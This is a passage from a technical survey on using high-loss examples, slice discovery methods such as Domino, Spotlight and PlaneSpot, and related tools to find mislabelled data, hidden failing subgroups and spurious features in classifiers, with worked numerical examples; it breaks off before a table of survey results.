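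The classifiers predicted the recorded label on 62% to 76% of the test pages where that label was wrong or doubtful. These figures slightly overstate how much the classifiers had learned from labeling mistakes, because some of those pages fit both their recorded category and another one. The effect is clearer in the tweets, where DeBERTa, trained on the crowd's majority labels, agreed with the crowd on 89.3% of the words and with the experts on only 82.0%.

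More powerful classifiers may be better at learning such patterns. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 classifiers on 1,428 ImageNet images whose labels crowd workers had corrected. NASNet-large predicted the original, wrong label on 20% of them and the corrected label on 66%. For ResNet-18, a much smaller network, the figures were 7% and 82%. However, the comparison may have favoured ResNet-18, because every corrected label was originally a suggestion from ResNet-50, a larger network of the same design.

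### Wrong labels and hard examples

Even without systematic label errors, the highest-loss examples include both mislabelled examples and correctly labelled ones that are hard or rare. In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested a training method that saves time by concentrating on high-loss examples but can't distinguish between these two kinds. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the method had an error rate of 4.4%, almost the same as normal training, while using only about a third of the examples in each pass. When half of the images had random labels, its error rate rose to 33.7%, compared with 13.3% for normal training, because it kept selecting the wrongly labelled images.

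With clean labels, the images that the method selected most often were correctly labelled but unusual. So what you find among the highest-loss examples depends heavily on how many labels are wrong. In a carefully labelled dataset, most of these examples may just be hard, and deleting them automatically would remove the rare cases that are most useful for training.

A person can often tell a wrong label from a correct label on an unusual image by looking. Northcutt and colleagues show a picture of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, the latter labelled "airplane". Confident learning flagged both, but human reviewers accepted the labels.

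For training examples, the course of training offers more information than the final loss. Consider a bird labelled "dog". Its own label pushes the network towards "dog", while all the correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird", so the network resists the wrong label for a long time. A dog of an uncommon breed meets less resistance. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, turned this into a score:

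area under the margin = the average, over all epochs, of (logit of the recorded label − highest other logit)

Suppose the difference for the uncommon dog is −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 over five epochs, and for the bird it is −3, −3, −2, −1 and 2. By the end, the network predicts "dog" for both, but the average difference is 1.0 for the dog and −1.4 for the bird. The bird's wrong label shows up in the average because its difference was negative for the first four epochs.

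Pleiss and colleagues also devised a way to set a cut-off. With ten classes, they move one in eleven training examples to an eleventh class that doesn't exist. The network can learn these fake labels only by memorising them, so their scores indicate how wrong labels score. The cut-off is the score that 99% of the fake labels fall below, and any real label at or below it counts as wrong. A second run gives fake labels to different examples, so that it can check the ones that had fake labels in the first. Both runs stop early, before the network memorises much.

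They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random. Removing the flagged examples and retraining lowered the error rate from 43.3% to 12.5%. Removing all the mislabeled examples and no others would have lowered it to 9.7%. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, the method removed 13% of the training images and reduced the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed wrong labels on only 6% of that dataset's test images, so many of the removed images were probably ambiguous or hard.

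Systematic errors are a problem for this method too. If most memos with a certain layout are labeled "letter", the network learns to predict "letter" for that layout, so the mislabeled memos don't have high loss. Larson and Leach raise this objection, though they tested only confident learning on RVL-CDIP.

Pellegrino and colleagues tried to stop the network from learning wrong labels. One of their two new training losses is zero when the probability of the recorded label is below a chosen value, so that example has no effect on training. They switch to this loss after one epoch of normal training, because at the start every label has a low probability. In nearly all of their experiments, the two losses improved the F1 score for finding wrong labels. But the correct label of a rare example can also have a low probability after one epoch. If the example then has no effect on training, the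 network may never learn it, and it will keep looking mislabelled.

### Correcting only some of the labels

Correcting test labels only where the classifier disagrees with them biases the measured accuracy upward. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, and a classifier predicts the true class for 900 of the 1,000, including 40 of the mislabeled ones. On the other 10 mislabeled examples, it predicts the wrong label, so those labels are never corrected and the predictions count as correct. The measured accuracy is then 91%, while the true accuracy is 90%.

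| | Examples | Truly right | Counted right at first | After correcting 40 labels | After correcting all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 950 | 860 | 860 | 860 | 860 |
| Wrong label, classifier disagrees | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong label, classifier repeats it | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 870 | 910 | 900 |

The measured accuracy starts at 87%, three points too low. It becomes 91% after the one-sided correction, which is one point too high. In general, once you have corrected every wrong label that the classifier disagrees with, the remaining error is

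measured accuracy − true accuracy = wrong labels that the classifier repeats / all examples

This can never be negative, so the correction always errs in the classifier's favour. In the example, the corrected figure of 91% is still closer to the truth than 87%. The correction helps much less if the classifier has learned most of the mistakes. When Chong and colleagues corrected the highest-loss words in the tweets with 5% wrong labels, measured accuracy rose from 89.3% to 92.9%, close to the true accuracy of 93.0%. In the version with the crowd's majority labels, they corrected the 20% of words with the highest loss, but measured accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 88.5%, still well above the true accuracy of 82.0%.

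One-sided correction also distorts comparisons between classifiers. Suppose a second classifier is also right on 900 of the 1,000 examples and also repeats 10 of the 50 wrong labels, but its 10 are all among the 40 you corrected. It gets 860 of the correctly labelled examples right and 30 of the 40 corrected ones. It is also right about the 10 examples that are still mislabelled, but these count as errors. Its measured accuracy is 89%, two points below the first classifier's, though both are equally accurate. The gap arises only because you used the first classifier to find the wrong labels. For this reason, Chong and colleagues warn against using their method to clean a benchmark for comparing different kinds of model.

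To estimate the bias, you can check a random sample of the 870 examples where the prediction and the label initially agreed. If you read 200 and find two wrong labels, the best estimate is about nine among the 870, and you would lower the 91% accuracy by 0.9 points. With so few errors in the sample, though, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 31 wrong labels, so the true accuracy could be from 87.9% to 90.9%.

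## From single errors to groups on which the classifier fails

Once you have corrected the wrong labels, the remaining mistakes are the classifier's own. Suppose it classified an X-ray of a broken hip as healthy. It may miss 2% of fractures of every kind, or it may miss 10% of fractures like this one. The image and its loss would be the same in both cases, so you need to know how the classifier does on similar X-rays, including the ones it gets right, which are much further down the high-loss list. You also need to decide what "similar" means, because the image belongs to many groups, such as fractures that are hard to see, X-rays of older women and pictures from one particular machine.

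### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a dataset contains unlabelled groups that affect how well a classifier learns and performs, and what happens to patients. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several visibly different kinds of tumour, and the overall metrics mostly reflect performance on the common kinds.

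Their clearest example is a classifier that detects hip fractures. It had an AUC of 0.994, which is close to perfect separation. A radiologist then labelled 643 fractures by location and appearance, which made it possible to calculate the sensitivity (the recall for fractures) of each kind. These are some of the results:

| Kind of fracture | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All fractures | 643 | 0.981 |
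| Pertrochanteric (below the neck of the thigh bone) | 319 | 0.997 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |

By these figures, the classifier missed about 12 fractures, of which about 7 were cervical and about 4 were subtle (a fracture can be both). If it had missed all 38 subtle fractures, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 0.93. Because there are so few subtle fractures, the estimated share missed is rough, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 25%, but even 3% is worse than the overall miss rate of 1.9%.

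Classifiers don't always do badly on rare groups. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", only 11% of the abnormal ones showed metal hardware such as screws, but the classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on that group, compared with 0.91 overall. On degenerative joint disease, which was much more common, the AUC was only 0.76. The signs of that disease are subtle, and only 60% of the cases were labelled abnormal, so the classifier had learned from many wrong labels.

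Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. First, an expert can list them in advance and label the test data accordingly, as the radiologist did with the hip fractures, but this covers only groups the expert thinks of. Second, someone can read the mistakes and look for a pattern, which is what most people do with a high-loss list. This takes less labelling, but it depends on the reader recognising the pattern, and a rare group may contribute only two or three mistakes. Third, an algorithm can search for groups with a high error rate, which is known as slice discovery.

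### How slice discovery works

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) lists the usual steps for finding groups on which a classifier fails. An algorithm turns every held-out example into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar examples get similar lists. Some methods then shorten the lists. The algorithm sorts the examples into clusters and ranks the clusters by a metric such as accuracy. A person or another program then has to work out what the examples in a cluster with poor results have in common.

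Most methods take the embedding from the classifier's own second-to-last layer. Newer ones often use CLIP, a network that learned from pictures and their captions and gives a picture and a phrase that fits it similar embeddings. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built their method around this property. With photographs, Domino works like this:

1. Compute the CLIP embedding of every held-out photograph.
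2. Fit a mixture model, which treats the dataset as a blend of clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embedding, its own mix of recorded labels and its own mix of predictions.
3. Rank the clusters by how much the predictions differ from the recorded labels.
4. Average the embeddings in a cluster and subtract the average for the cluster's most common class. Then compare the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and return the closest one.

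The subtraction in the last step removes what all members of the class share. For a cluster of cars at night, it takes away most of "car" and leaves something closer to "night".

In the second step, Domino looks for the clusters that make the whole dataset most probable. Each example contributes

the sum over all clusters j of P(j) × P(embedding | j) × P(recorded label | j)^γ × P(prediction | j)^γ

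The number γ controls how much the errors affect the clusters. If γ is 0, the clusters depend only on what the pictures look like. If it is large, each cluster tends to contain a single kind of error, such as cars classified as trucks. Suppose a car misclassified as a truck looks equally typical of two clusters of the same size, which differ only in that 90% of the predictions are "truck" in the first and 10% in the second. With γ = 1, the car is 9 times as likely to belong to the first cluster as to the second. With γ = 10, the default, it is about 3.5 billion times as likely. A long embedding can easily produce ratios of that size too, and would outweigh the errors if γ were small.

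d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, had earlier taken a simpler approach that looks for one bad region at a time. Spotlight uses the classifier's own embedding and gives each example a weight that is 1 at the centre of the region and falls to 0 at its edge:

weight = max(1 − τ × (distance from the centre)², 0)

Spotlight then moves the centre and adjusts τ, which sets the width, to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. The weights must add up to at least a minimum, typically 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, because otherwise the region could shrink to the single example with the highest loss. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the examples it has already found and searches again. A region can include examples from several classes.

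*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which works on one class at a time. PlaneSpot also starts from the classifier's embedding, but compresses it to two numbers, so each image becomes a point on a plane. It adds the classifier's confidence in the class as a third number and clusters the points. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors. A cluster with 8 errors in 10 images scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, while one with 40 errors in 100 scores 0.4 × 40 = 16 and ranks higher.

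### What this adds to a sorted list

Slice discovery can find a group whose members all have moderate losses. Suppose a classifier sorts product reviews into positive and negative. Among 300 ordinary English reviews, 6 are mislabeled and have a loss of 7 each, while the rest have a loss of 0.05 each. Among 50 Spanish reviews, half have a loss of 1.6 and half have a loss of 0.3. The mislabeled reviews come first in a list sorted by loss. But the average loss is 0.19 for the English reviews and 0.95 for the Spanish ones, so a search for groups with a high average loss would find the Spanish reviews first.

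d'Eon and colleagues found almost exactly this when they ran Spotlight on 20,000 Amazon reviews. The first region contained many reviews in Spanish, which the classifier, trained only on English, consistently classified as negative. Another contained reviews that mentioned returns and customer service. The reviews with the highest losses, by contrast, were almost all mislabelled. One of them called a CD a waste of money but had a rating of four or five stars.

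The results on images were similar. For a classifier that predicted gender from photos of faces, Spotlight found one region of faces in profile, another of young children and a third of faces in shadow, while the high-loss list contained a mix of blurry, badly lit and partly hidden faces. On ImageNet, the regions contained pictures of tools, green plants or dogs. The high-loss list there contained mostly pictures with unexpected labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel holding a slice of pizza.

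On chest X-rays, though, Spotlight revealed little beyond what the list of highest-loss images already showed. It found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both groups were also easy to spot in the list. d'Eon and colleagues judged most of these groups by eye, so the comparison shows that Spotlight's regions are easier to describe than the top of the list, but not that they help people find more real failures.

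### Dependence on the embedding

A clustering algorithm can separate night photographs from day photographs only if their embeddings differ. To measure how much the choice of embedding matters, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a classifier and at least one group on which they knew the classifier did badly. Some of the groups were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and some lacked a feature that usually went with the class. Some classifiers were real, and others were simulated so that errors outside the chosen group would be random. Their method, Domino, found the group in 36% of the cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

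The main measure was precision-at-10, the share of a cluster's ten most typical members that belong to the known group. For natural images and real classifiers, CLIP did no better than BiT, a network trained on images alone. Both beat the classifier's own embedding by nearly 15 percentage points. This is a problem for methods like Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use that embedding, because a classifier that never learned to tell two kinds of picture apart may give them similar embeddings.

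The classifier's own embedding did much better when the failures came from a feature the classifier had learned to rely on, presumably because the embedding then has to represent that feature. In those cases, even Domino's clustering did worse than a baseline that split the examples into the cells of the confusion matrix. For example, if a classifier has learned to associate sky with birds, many of its false alarms will be pictures of sky without birds, and these all fall in the same cell. This is one more reason to read each cell separately, as in the screening example, before trying anything more complicated.

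For specialised data, a general-purpose embedding may be a poor choice. On chest X-rays with simulated classifiers, an embedding trained on medical images and text had a precision-at-10 of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the general-purpose BiT. Few projects have enough paired images and text to train such an embedding.

### How many failing groups the methods find

A classifier may fail on groups that nobody knows about, which makes it hard to say how many of them a method has missed. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem by generating simple pictures of squares, circles and other shapes. They trained classifiers to detect squares but gave wrong labels to every training picture in one to three chosen groups. The classifiers were right about 99% of the time outside those groups and almost never inside them. They did something similar with real photographs, although those classifiers could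 also have other weaknesses.

A group counted as found if the clusters that belonged to it covered enough of its images. For the generated pictures, a cluster belonged to a group if at least 80% of its images came from that group, and together such clusters had to contain at least 80% of the group. For the photographs, both thresholds were 50%. These are the average shares of groups found:

| Method | Generated pictures | Photographs |
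|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Barlow is an earlier method that uses a decision tree. Even with the easier thresholds, every method did much worse on photographs, and the best one missed about half of the groups. The methods also found a smaller share of the groups when a classifier had more failing groups, often because they merged two groups into one cluster. Real failures are usually less extreme than the ones in these tests, which probably makes them harder to find. So a search that finds no failing groups is weak evidence that none exist.

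### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Even when an algorithm returns a useful cluster, someone has to describe it correctly. If a team wrongly concludes that its classifier fails on stop signs in snow, it may waste months collecting snowy pictures. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often such descriptions are right.

They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took the top four clusters from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, 40 in total. As a baseline, they added 20 sets of randomly chosen misclassified images. The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience in machine learning. Each saw 12 of the 60 sets, without knowing where they came from, and wrote down one group for each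 set on which they thought the network did badly. Three people saw each set, which gave 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find images that might match it, then confirmed up to 40 of them by hand. The hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the rest. Of the 136, 70 were correct (51%):

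| Images shown | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot clusters | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino clusters | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. This is some of the best evidence that slice discovery helps people, but the baseline was a random sample of mistakes, so we don't know how people would have done with a high-loss list. The images used to check hypotheses also seem to have come from the same test set that the algorithms had searched, so some could have been in the original cluster, which would make a hypothesis look better than it was.

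The percentages also depend on how the matching images were chosen. CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views, which are easier for the network. When Johnson and colleagues compared the matching images with all images of the object, the shares of correct hypotheses fell to 20%, 41% and 53%. When they also changed the search to favour images that fit the description better than they fit the object's name alone, the shares rose to 48%, 67% and 89%. Domino had the highest share every time, and random mistakes had the lowest.

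### Why a coherent cluster can mislead

Johnson and colleagues found no support for trusting a cluster more because its members clearly have something in common. The number of images that matched a participant's description had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images in a Domino or PlaneSpot cluster matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, about the same as the 61% for all clusters from those two methods.

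This happens because the algorithms look for errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If there are 200 such pictures, it gets 20 wrong. An algorithm that puts those 20 in a cluster has produced a coherent group with an accuracy of 0%, and anyone who looks at it will conclude that the classifier can't recognise zebras when people are present. The other 180 pictures, which the algorithm left out, would correct this impression.

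*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and presents a separate tool, SemSlicer, for testing them. Given a description, SemSlicer tries to find every matching example, including those the classifier got right. Measuring error rates on new images, as in the earlier test of night photographs, is another way to test a hypothesis.

People also disagree about what they see. All three participants described the same group, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot clusters, and they described three different groups for 30%. Having several people describe a cluster independently is an easy way to get more hypotheses to test.

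### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) avoids having to describe clusters afterwards by choosing the descriptions before forming the groups. A language model that can process images first proposes properties that might matter, such as the background, the lighting or whether something hides part of the object, and tags every image with them. The algorithm then calculates the classifier's accuracy for combinations of tags, such as "night" and "partly hidden". Each group also includes the images that the classifier got right.

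The number of tag combinations makes the search difficult. With 20 properties and four possible tags for each, there are about 76,000 groups with up to three tags. HiBug2 saves time by dropping any group with fewer than 10 images, since adding another tag cannot make it larger. With this and other shortcuts, the search was 510 times as fast as a naive one. Chen and colleagues report about 500 error groups for CLIP used as an image classifier.

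With so many groups, some will look bad by chance. If a classifier has an error rate of 10%, a group of 10 images that are no harder than average has about a 1.3% chance of containing four or more errors. Among 10,000 groups of that size, about 130 would have an error rate of 40% or more by chance alone.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, returned to embeddings but made coherence part of what the algorithm maximises. Their method, MCSD, links each example to its nearest neighbours and chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for every example, to maximise

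the sum of w × loss over all examples + λ × the sum of w × w′ over all linked pairs

The total weight can't exceed a set share of the dataset. The first part of the objective favours examples with high losses, and the second, scaled by λ, favours examples with many links to one another. With λ = 0, the method would return the top of the high-loss list. It needs only losses and embeddings, so it also works for tasks other than classification.

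Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on dcbench, the benchmark that grew out of the Domino study. The figures are precision-at-10, by the reason the classifier did badly on the known group:

| Method | Correlated feature | Rare in training | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

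PlaneSpot, which came first in Plumb and colleagues' tests, is last here. In both comparisons, as in the Domino study, the paper's own method came first. The rankings may depend heavily on the benchmark and on how carefully each team tuned the competing methods.

Yu and colleagues make the more basic objection that these benchmarks test whether a method can recover known groups. The groups come from existing annotations, such as hair colour in photographs of faces, so a method gets no credit for finding a real failure that the annotations don't cover. Yu and colleagues propose instead measuring how densely linked a group's members are, which requires no annotations. This measure ranked the methods in roughly the same order as precision did. But MCSD directly maximises it, so its high score is unsurprising. A densely linked group can also still mislead in the same way as the zebras.

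*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that first predicts concepts, such as "medium size" or "heavy makeup", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. One can therefore change a single concept and see how much the class prediction changes. CB-SLICE identifies the concepts that matter most for the classifier's mistakes, clusters the mistakes by their predicted concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that define it.

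In one version of the test, CB-SLICE's precision-at-10 was between 0.78 and 0.95 on four datasets, compared with 0.44 to 0.72 for Domino and 0.20 to 0.60 for HiBug2. An older method, GEORGE, matched it on one dataset. CB-SLICE also found a failure that nobody had planted. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, the classifier tended to mistake a 3 on the right for a 2. People want slice discovery to find failures like this, but Konforti and colleagues could assess such discoveries only by looking at examples, because there was no known answer to compare them with.

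CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified examples, so every group it returns has an error rate of 100%. The error rate among all examples of the same kind can be far lower. One known group in the tests was land birds photographed against water, and the classifier got about 80% of them right. The method also requires concept labels, which for the bird photographs meant 112 labels per picture in addition to the background.

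Such a description can't include a concept that nobody has named, and some failures may have no obvious name. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that embeddings can hide these failures too, because networks learn to ignore variations that don't help with the task, such as noise from a particular machine. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu clustered X-rays by how much coarse and fine detail each image contains, without using the classifier, and then measured its performance in each cluster.

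In one public collection of X-rays, the classifier had an AUC of 0.835 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Splitting the images by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, but the worst group that Halimi and colleagues found had an AUC of 0.645.

But that group is hard to act on. It combines all the clusters with fewer than 10 images, so its members are unusual but not necessarily similar to each other. In another collection, performance on the equivalent group was better than average for two of the three conditions tested. Halimi and colleagues at the company AZmed found no visible or demographic differences that readily explained the gaps, so a developer would not know what kind of X-ray to collect to fix the problem.

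## When high-loss examples expose a spurious feature, and when they cannot

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature can fail on a group in which that feature points to the wrong class. Suppose someone photographs equal numbers of edible and poisonous mushrooms, and lays a ruler beside nearly all the poisonous ones but few of the edible ones. A classifier that responds only to the ruler will be accurate on these photographs. Its loss will be high only on poisonous mushrooms without a ruler and edible ones with one. If these exceptions fill the top of the high-loss list, a reader has a good chance of noticing the ruler. But the list can include such exceptions only if the held-out data contain them.

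Here is what happens on 10,000 held-out photographs if the classifier relies wholly on the ruler, and gives its prediction a probability equal to how often ruler and label agree:

| Ruler and label agree | Errors | Loss on each error | Accuracy where the ruler carries no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 4.61 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 6.91 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | – | 50% |

Rarer exceptions have higher losses, so the highest-loss list exposes the spurious feature well as long as the held-out data contains some exceptions. In the last row it contains none, and the classifier labels every held-out example correctly. If its users never include a ruler in their photos, it will label every poisonous mushroom edible.

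A small held-out set can miss exceptions that exist in the data. If they make up 0.1% of the data, a random set of 500 photographs has a 61% chance of containing none (0.999^500). You would need about 3,000 photographs for a 95% chance of at least one. Even if the set does contain a single exception, it looks like any other odd mistake.

Most classifiers combine real and spurious features. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which each feature matches the label with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. Logistic regression then gives each feature a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), adds the weights of features that point to one class, and subtracts the weights of those that point to the other. If the shape of the mushroom's cap matches the label 90% of the time and the ruler matches it 99% of the time, their weights are 2.20 and 4.60. When the ruler points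 to the wrong class and the cap points to the right one, the ruler's larger weight makes the prediction wrong, and the loss is 2.48.

If the ruler is right only 85% of the time, its weight is 1.73 and the cap outweighs it. The classifier now gets the exception right, with a loss of 0.49. The loss would have been 0.11 with the cap alone, so the classifier still relies on the ruler. The only exceptions it gets wrong are mushrooms whose caps are also misleading, and a reader would probably blame the cap for those mistakes.

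### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In the best-known success, exceptions to the spurious feature were common and an expert read the errors. In their work on hidden stratification, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a chest X-ray classifier that detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, among other conditions. Doctors usually treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist looked through the false alarms and missed cases and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

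The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC was 0.87, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. Patients with a drain were already being treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill, so the classifier did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) found a similar gap, 0.90 against 0.72, with another classifier trained on the same collection.

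The radiologist reviewed mistakes without ranking them by loss, but reading the missed cases from highest loss to lowest would probably have revealed the same thing. One in five collapsed lungs had no drain, and a radiologist knows what a drain is and why the classifier shouldn't rely on it.

The gap in AUC doesn't prove that the classifier relied on drains, because untreated collapsed lungs might also be smaller and harder to see. *RadEdit* (2023) tested this more directly on a different collection. It used an image generator to erase the collapsed lung from X-rays and leave the drain in place. A classifier trained on that collection was 93.3% accurate on the real test set but 17.9% accurate on about 630 edited images, so it still reported a collapsed lung in most of them. A second classifier, which had also learned to outline collapsed lungs and drains, scored 93.7% and 81.7%, so the edits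 explain at most a small part of the first classifier's drop.

The real test set contained only 16 X-rays with a drain and no collapsed lung. Even if the first classifier got all of them wrong, they could make up only a small part of its errors.

### Codes that lower the losses

The scanned documents of RVL-CDIP contain a spurious feature that is much harder to find by reading errors. The documents come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, in which the parties stamped pages with identification codes. Larson and Leach found codes on 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages. Documents with neighbouring codes tend to belong to the same category, perhaps because the companies kept similar documents in the same files. For example, about 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5.

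Larson and Leach trained a classifier on only the position, size, format and numbers of the codes. It put 69.2% of the test pages into the right one of 16 categories, compared with about 6% for guessing. They then erased the codes from the test pages to find out whether ordinary classifiers use them. Accuracy fell most for Donut, one of the leading models, which dropped 11 points, from 95.2% to 84.2%. Seven classifiers that use only the page image lost 3.1 to 4.8 points, and LayoutLMv3, which also uses the text, lost 2.1.

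Erasing the codes does not seem to have made the pages harder to classify in general. Larson and Leach tested six models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP, both with and without the codes, and five did slightly better without them. The sixth did worse only on file folders, where the code is often one of the few marks on the page.

The held-out losses would not reveal this reliance, because the test pages come from the same archive as the training pages and their codes follow the same numbering. A familiar code usually raises the probability of the recorded label and so lowers the loss. On some pages the code suggests the wrong label, and some of those pages may get a high loss. A reader would see a stamped number on them, but nearly every correctly classified page has one too. The classifier relies on the specific number, and nobody could tell by looking at a page that its number is typical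 of invoices.

The codes also hide wrong labels. The test set has 3,553 pages with a wrong or doubtful label for which the reviewers had no single replacement. Erasing the codes reduced the image classifiers' agreement with the recorded labels by 11.6 to 18.3 points on these pages, but by only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. So the codes mostly helped the classifiers reproduce labels that the page's content didn't support. These pages should rank near the top of the high-loss list, but the codes presumably push many of them down. Larson and Leach don't report losses, but ranking the pages again with the codes erased looks like an easy way to find more wrong labels.

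### Do mistakes concentrate on the exceptions?

A training method called Just Train Twice (JTT) depends on mistakes being concentrated where the spurious feature misleads, so it offers a test of whether they are. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first classifier briefly, collect the training examples it misclassifies, and train a second classifier on a dataset with extra copies of those examples. They measured how many of the collected mistakes came from the worst group, the one on which ordinary training gives the lowest accuracy:

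| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Worst group's share of training data | Its share of the mistakes | Share of the group among the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: water or land bird | Background | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

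The worst group is 2 to 16 times as common among the mistakes as in the data, and the classifier gets most of its members wrong. But someone reading 100 random mistakes would see only about 19 waterbirds on land, and about two examples from the worst group in MultiNLI.

The mistakes also include many examples on which the spurious feature indicates the correct class. The group sizes in Waterbirds imply that about 53% of the mistakes are waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suggest this is due to class imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds.

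Splitting the mistakes by class, as in the screening example, makes the background much easier to notice, especially among landbirds. By the same arithmetic, 5% of all landbirds in the training data have a water background, compared with about 95% of the misclassified ones. For waterbirds, 5% of all images have a land background, compared with about 27% of the misclassified ones. These are training mistakes from a classifier whose training was stopped early, so the figures for held-out images may differ.

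Liu and colleagues also looked at the highest-loss examples during another training method, which concentrates on the examples with the highest current losses. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up between 1% and 10% of the highest-loss fifth of the training data, depending on the stage of training. Because that method keeps pushing those losses down, a ranking made once, after ordinary training, could find more of the worst group. On CelebA, where the method used less than 1% of the data, the worst group was slightly more common among the highest-loss examples than among JTT's mistakes.

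JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings using a validation set labeled for the spurious feature. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% and 40.6%, so someone has to know about the feature already. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) adds that the set of mistakes JTT collects in its first step leaves out many exceptions.

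JTT cannot copy exceptions that the training data doesn't contain. *Diversify and Disambiguate* removed every exception from the Waterbirds training data and tested on images that still had them. Accuracy on the worst group was 7.0% with ordinary training and 26.5% with JTT, while guessing would give 50%. Neither accuracy could have been measured if the held-out images had come from the same filtered collection.

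Several spurious features can hide one another even when each has plenty of exceptions. Alavi added four marks, such as a border and a colour tint, to pictures of cats and dogs. Each mark matched the label 95% of the time, so about 19% of the pictures had at least one misleading mark, but in most of those the other three still pointed to the right class. The classifier had a test accuracy of 99.2% but 0.0% on its worst group, and JTT reached only 0.2% on the worst group. All four marks mislead on only one picture in 160,000, and the training set had 8,000.

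### Explanation methods

Explanation methods aim to show what a classifier relies on even when it is right, so they might help when exceptions are missing. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Feature attribution marks the parts of an image that affected the prediction. Concept activation measures how strongly the prediction depends on a concept the user names. Training-point ranking lists the training images that influenced the prediction most.

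They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images and trained classifiers to rely on it. In hand X-rays sorted by the patient's age, for example, they put the tag on every image from a child before puberty. Feature attribution marked the tag on images that had one, but it also tended to mark the tag when the classifier didn't rely on it. On images without a tag, the explanations gave little sign that anything was wrong. Blur was the hardest feature to detect, even for someone who knew to look for it.

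Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned in advance about possible spurious features. These are the median answers:

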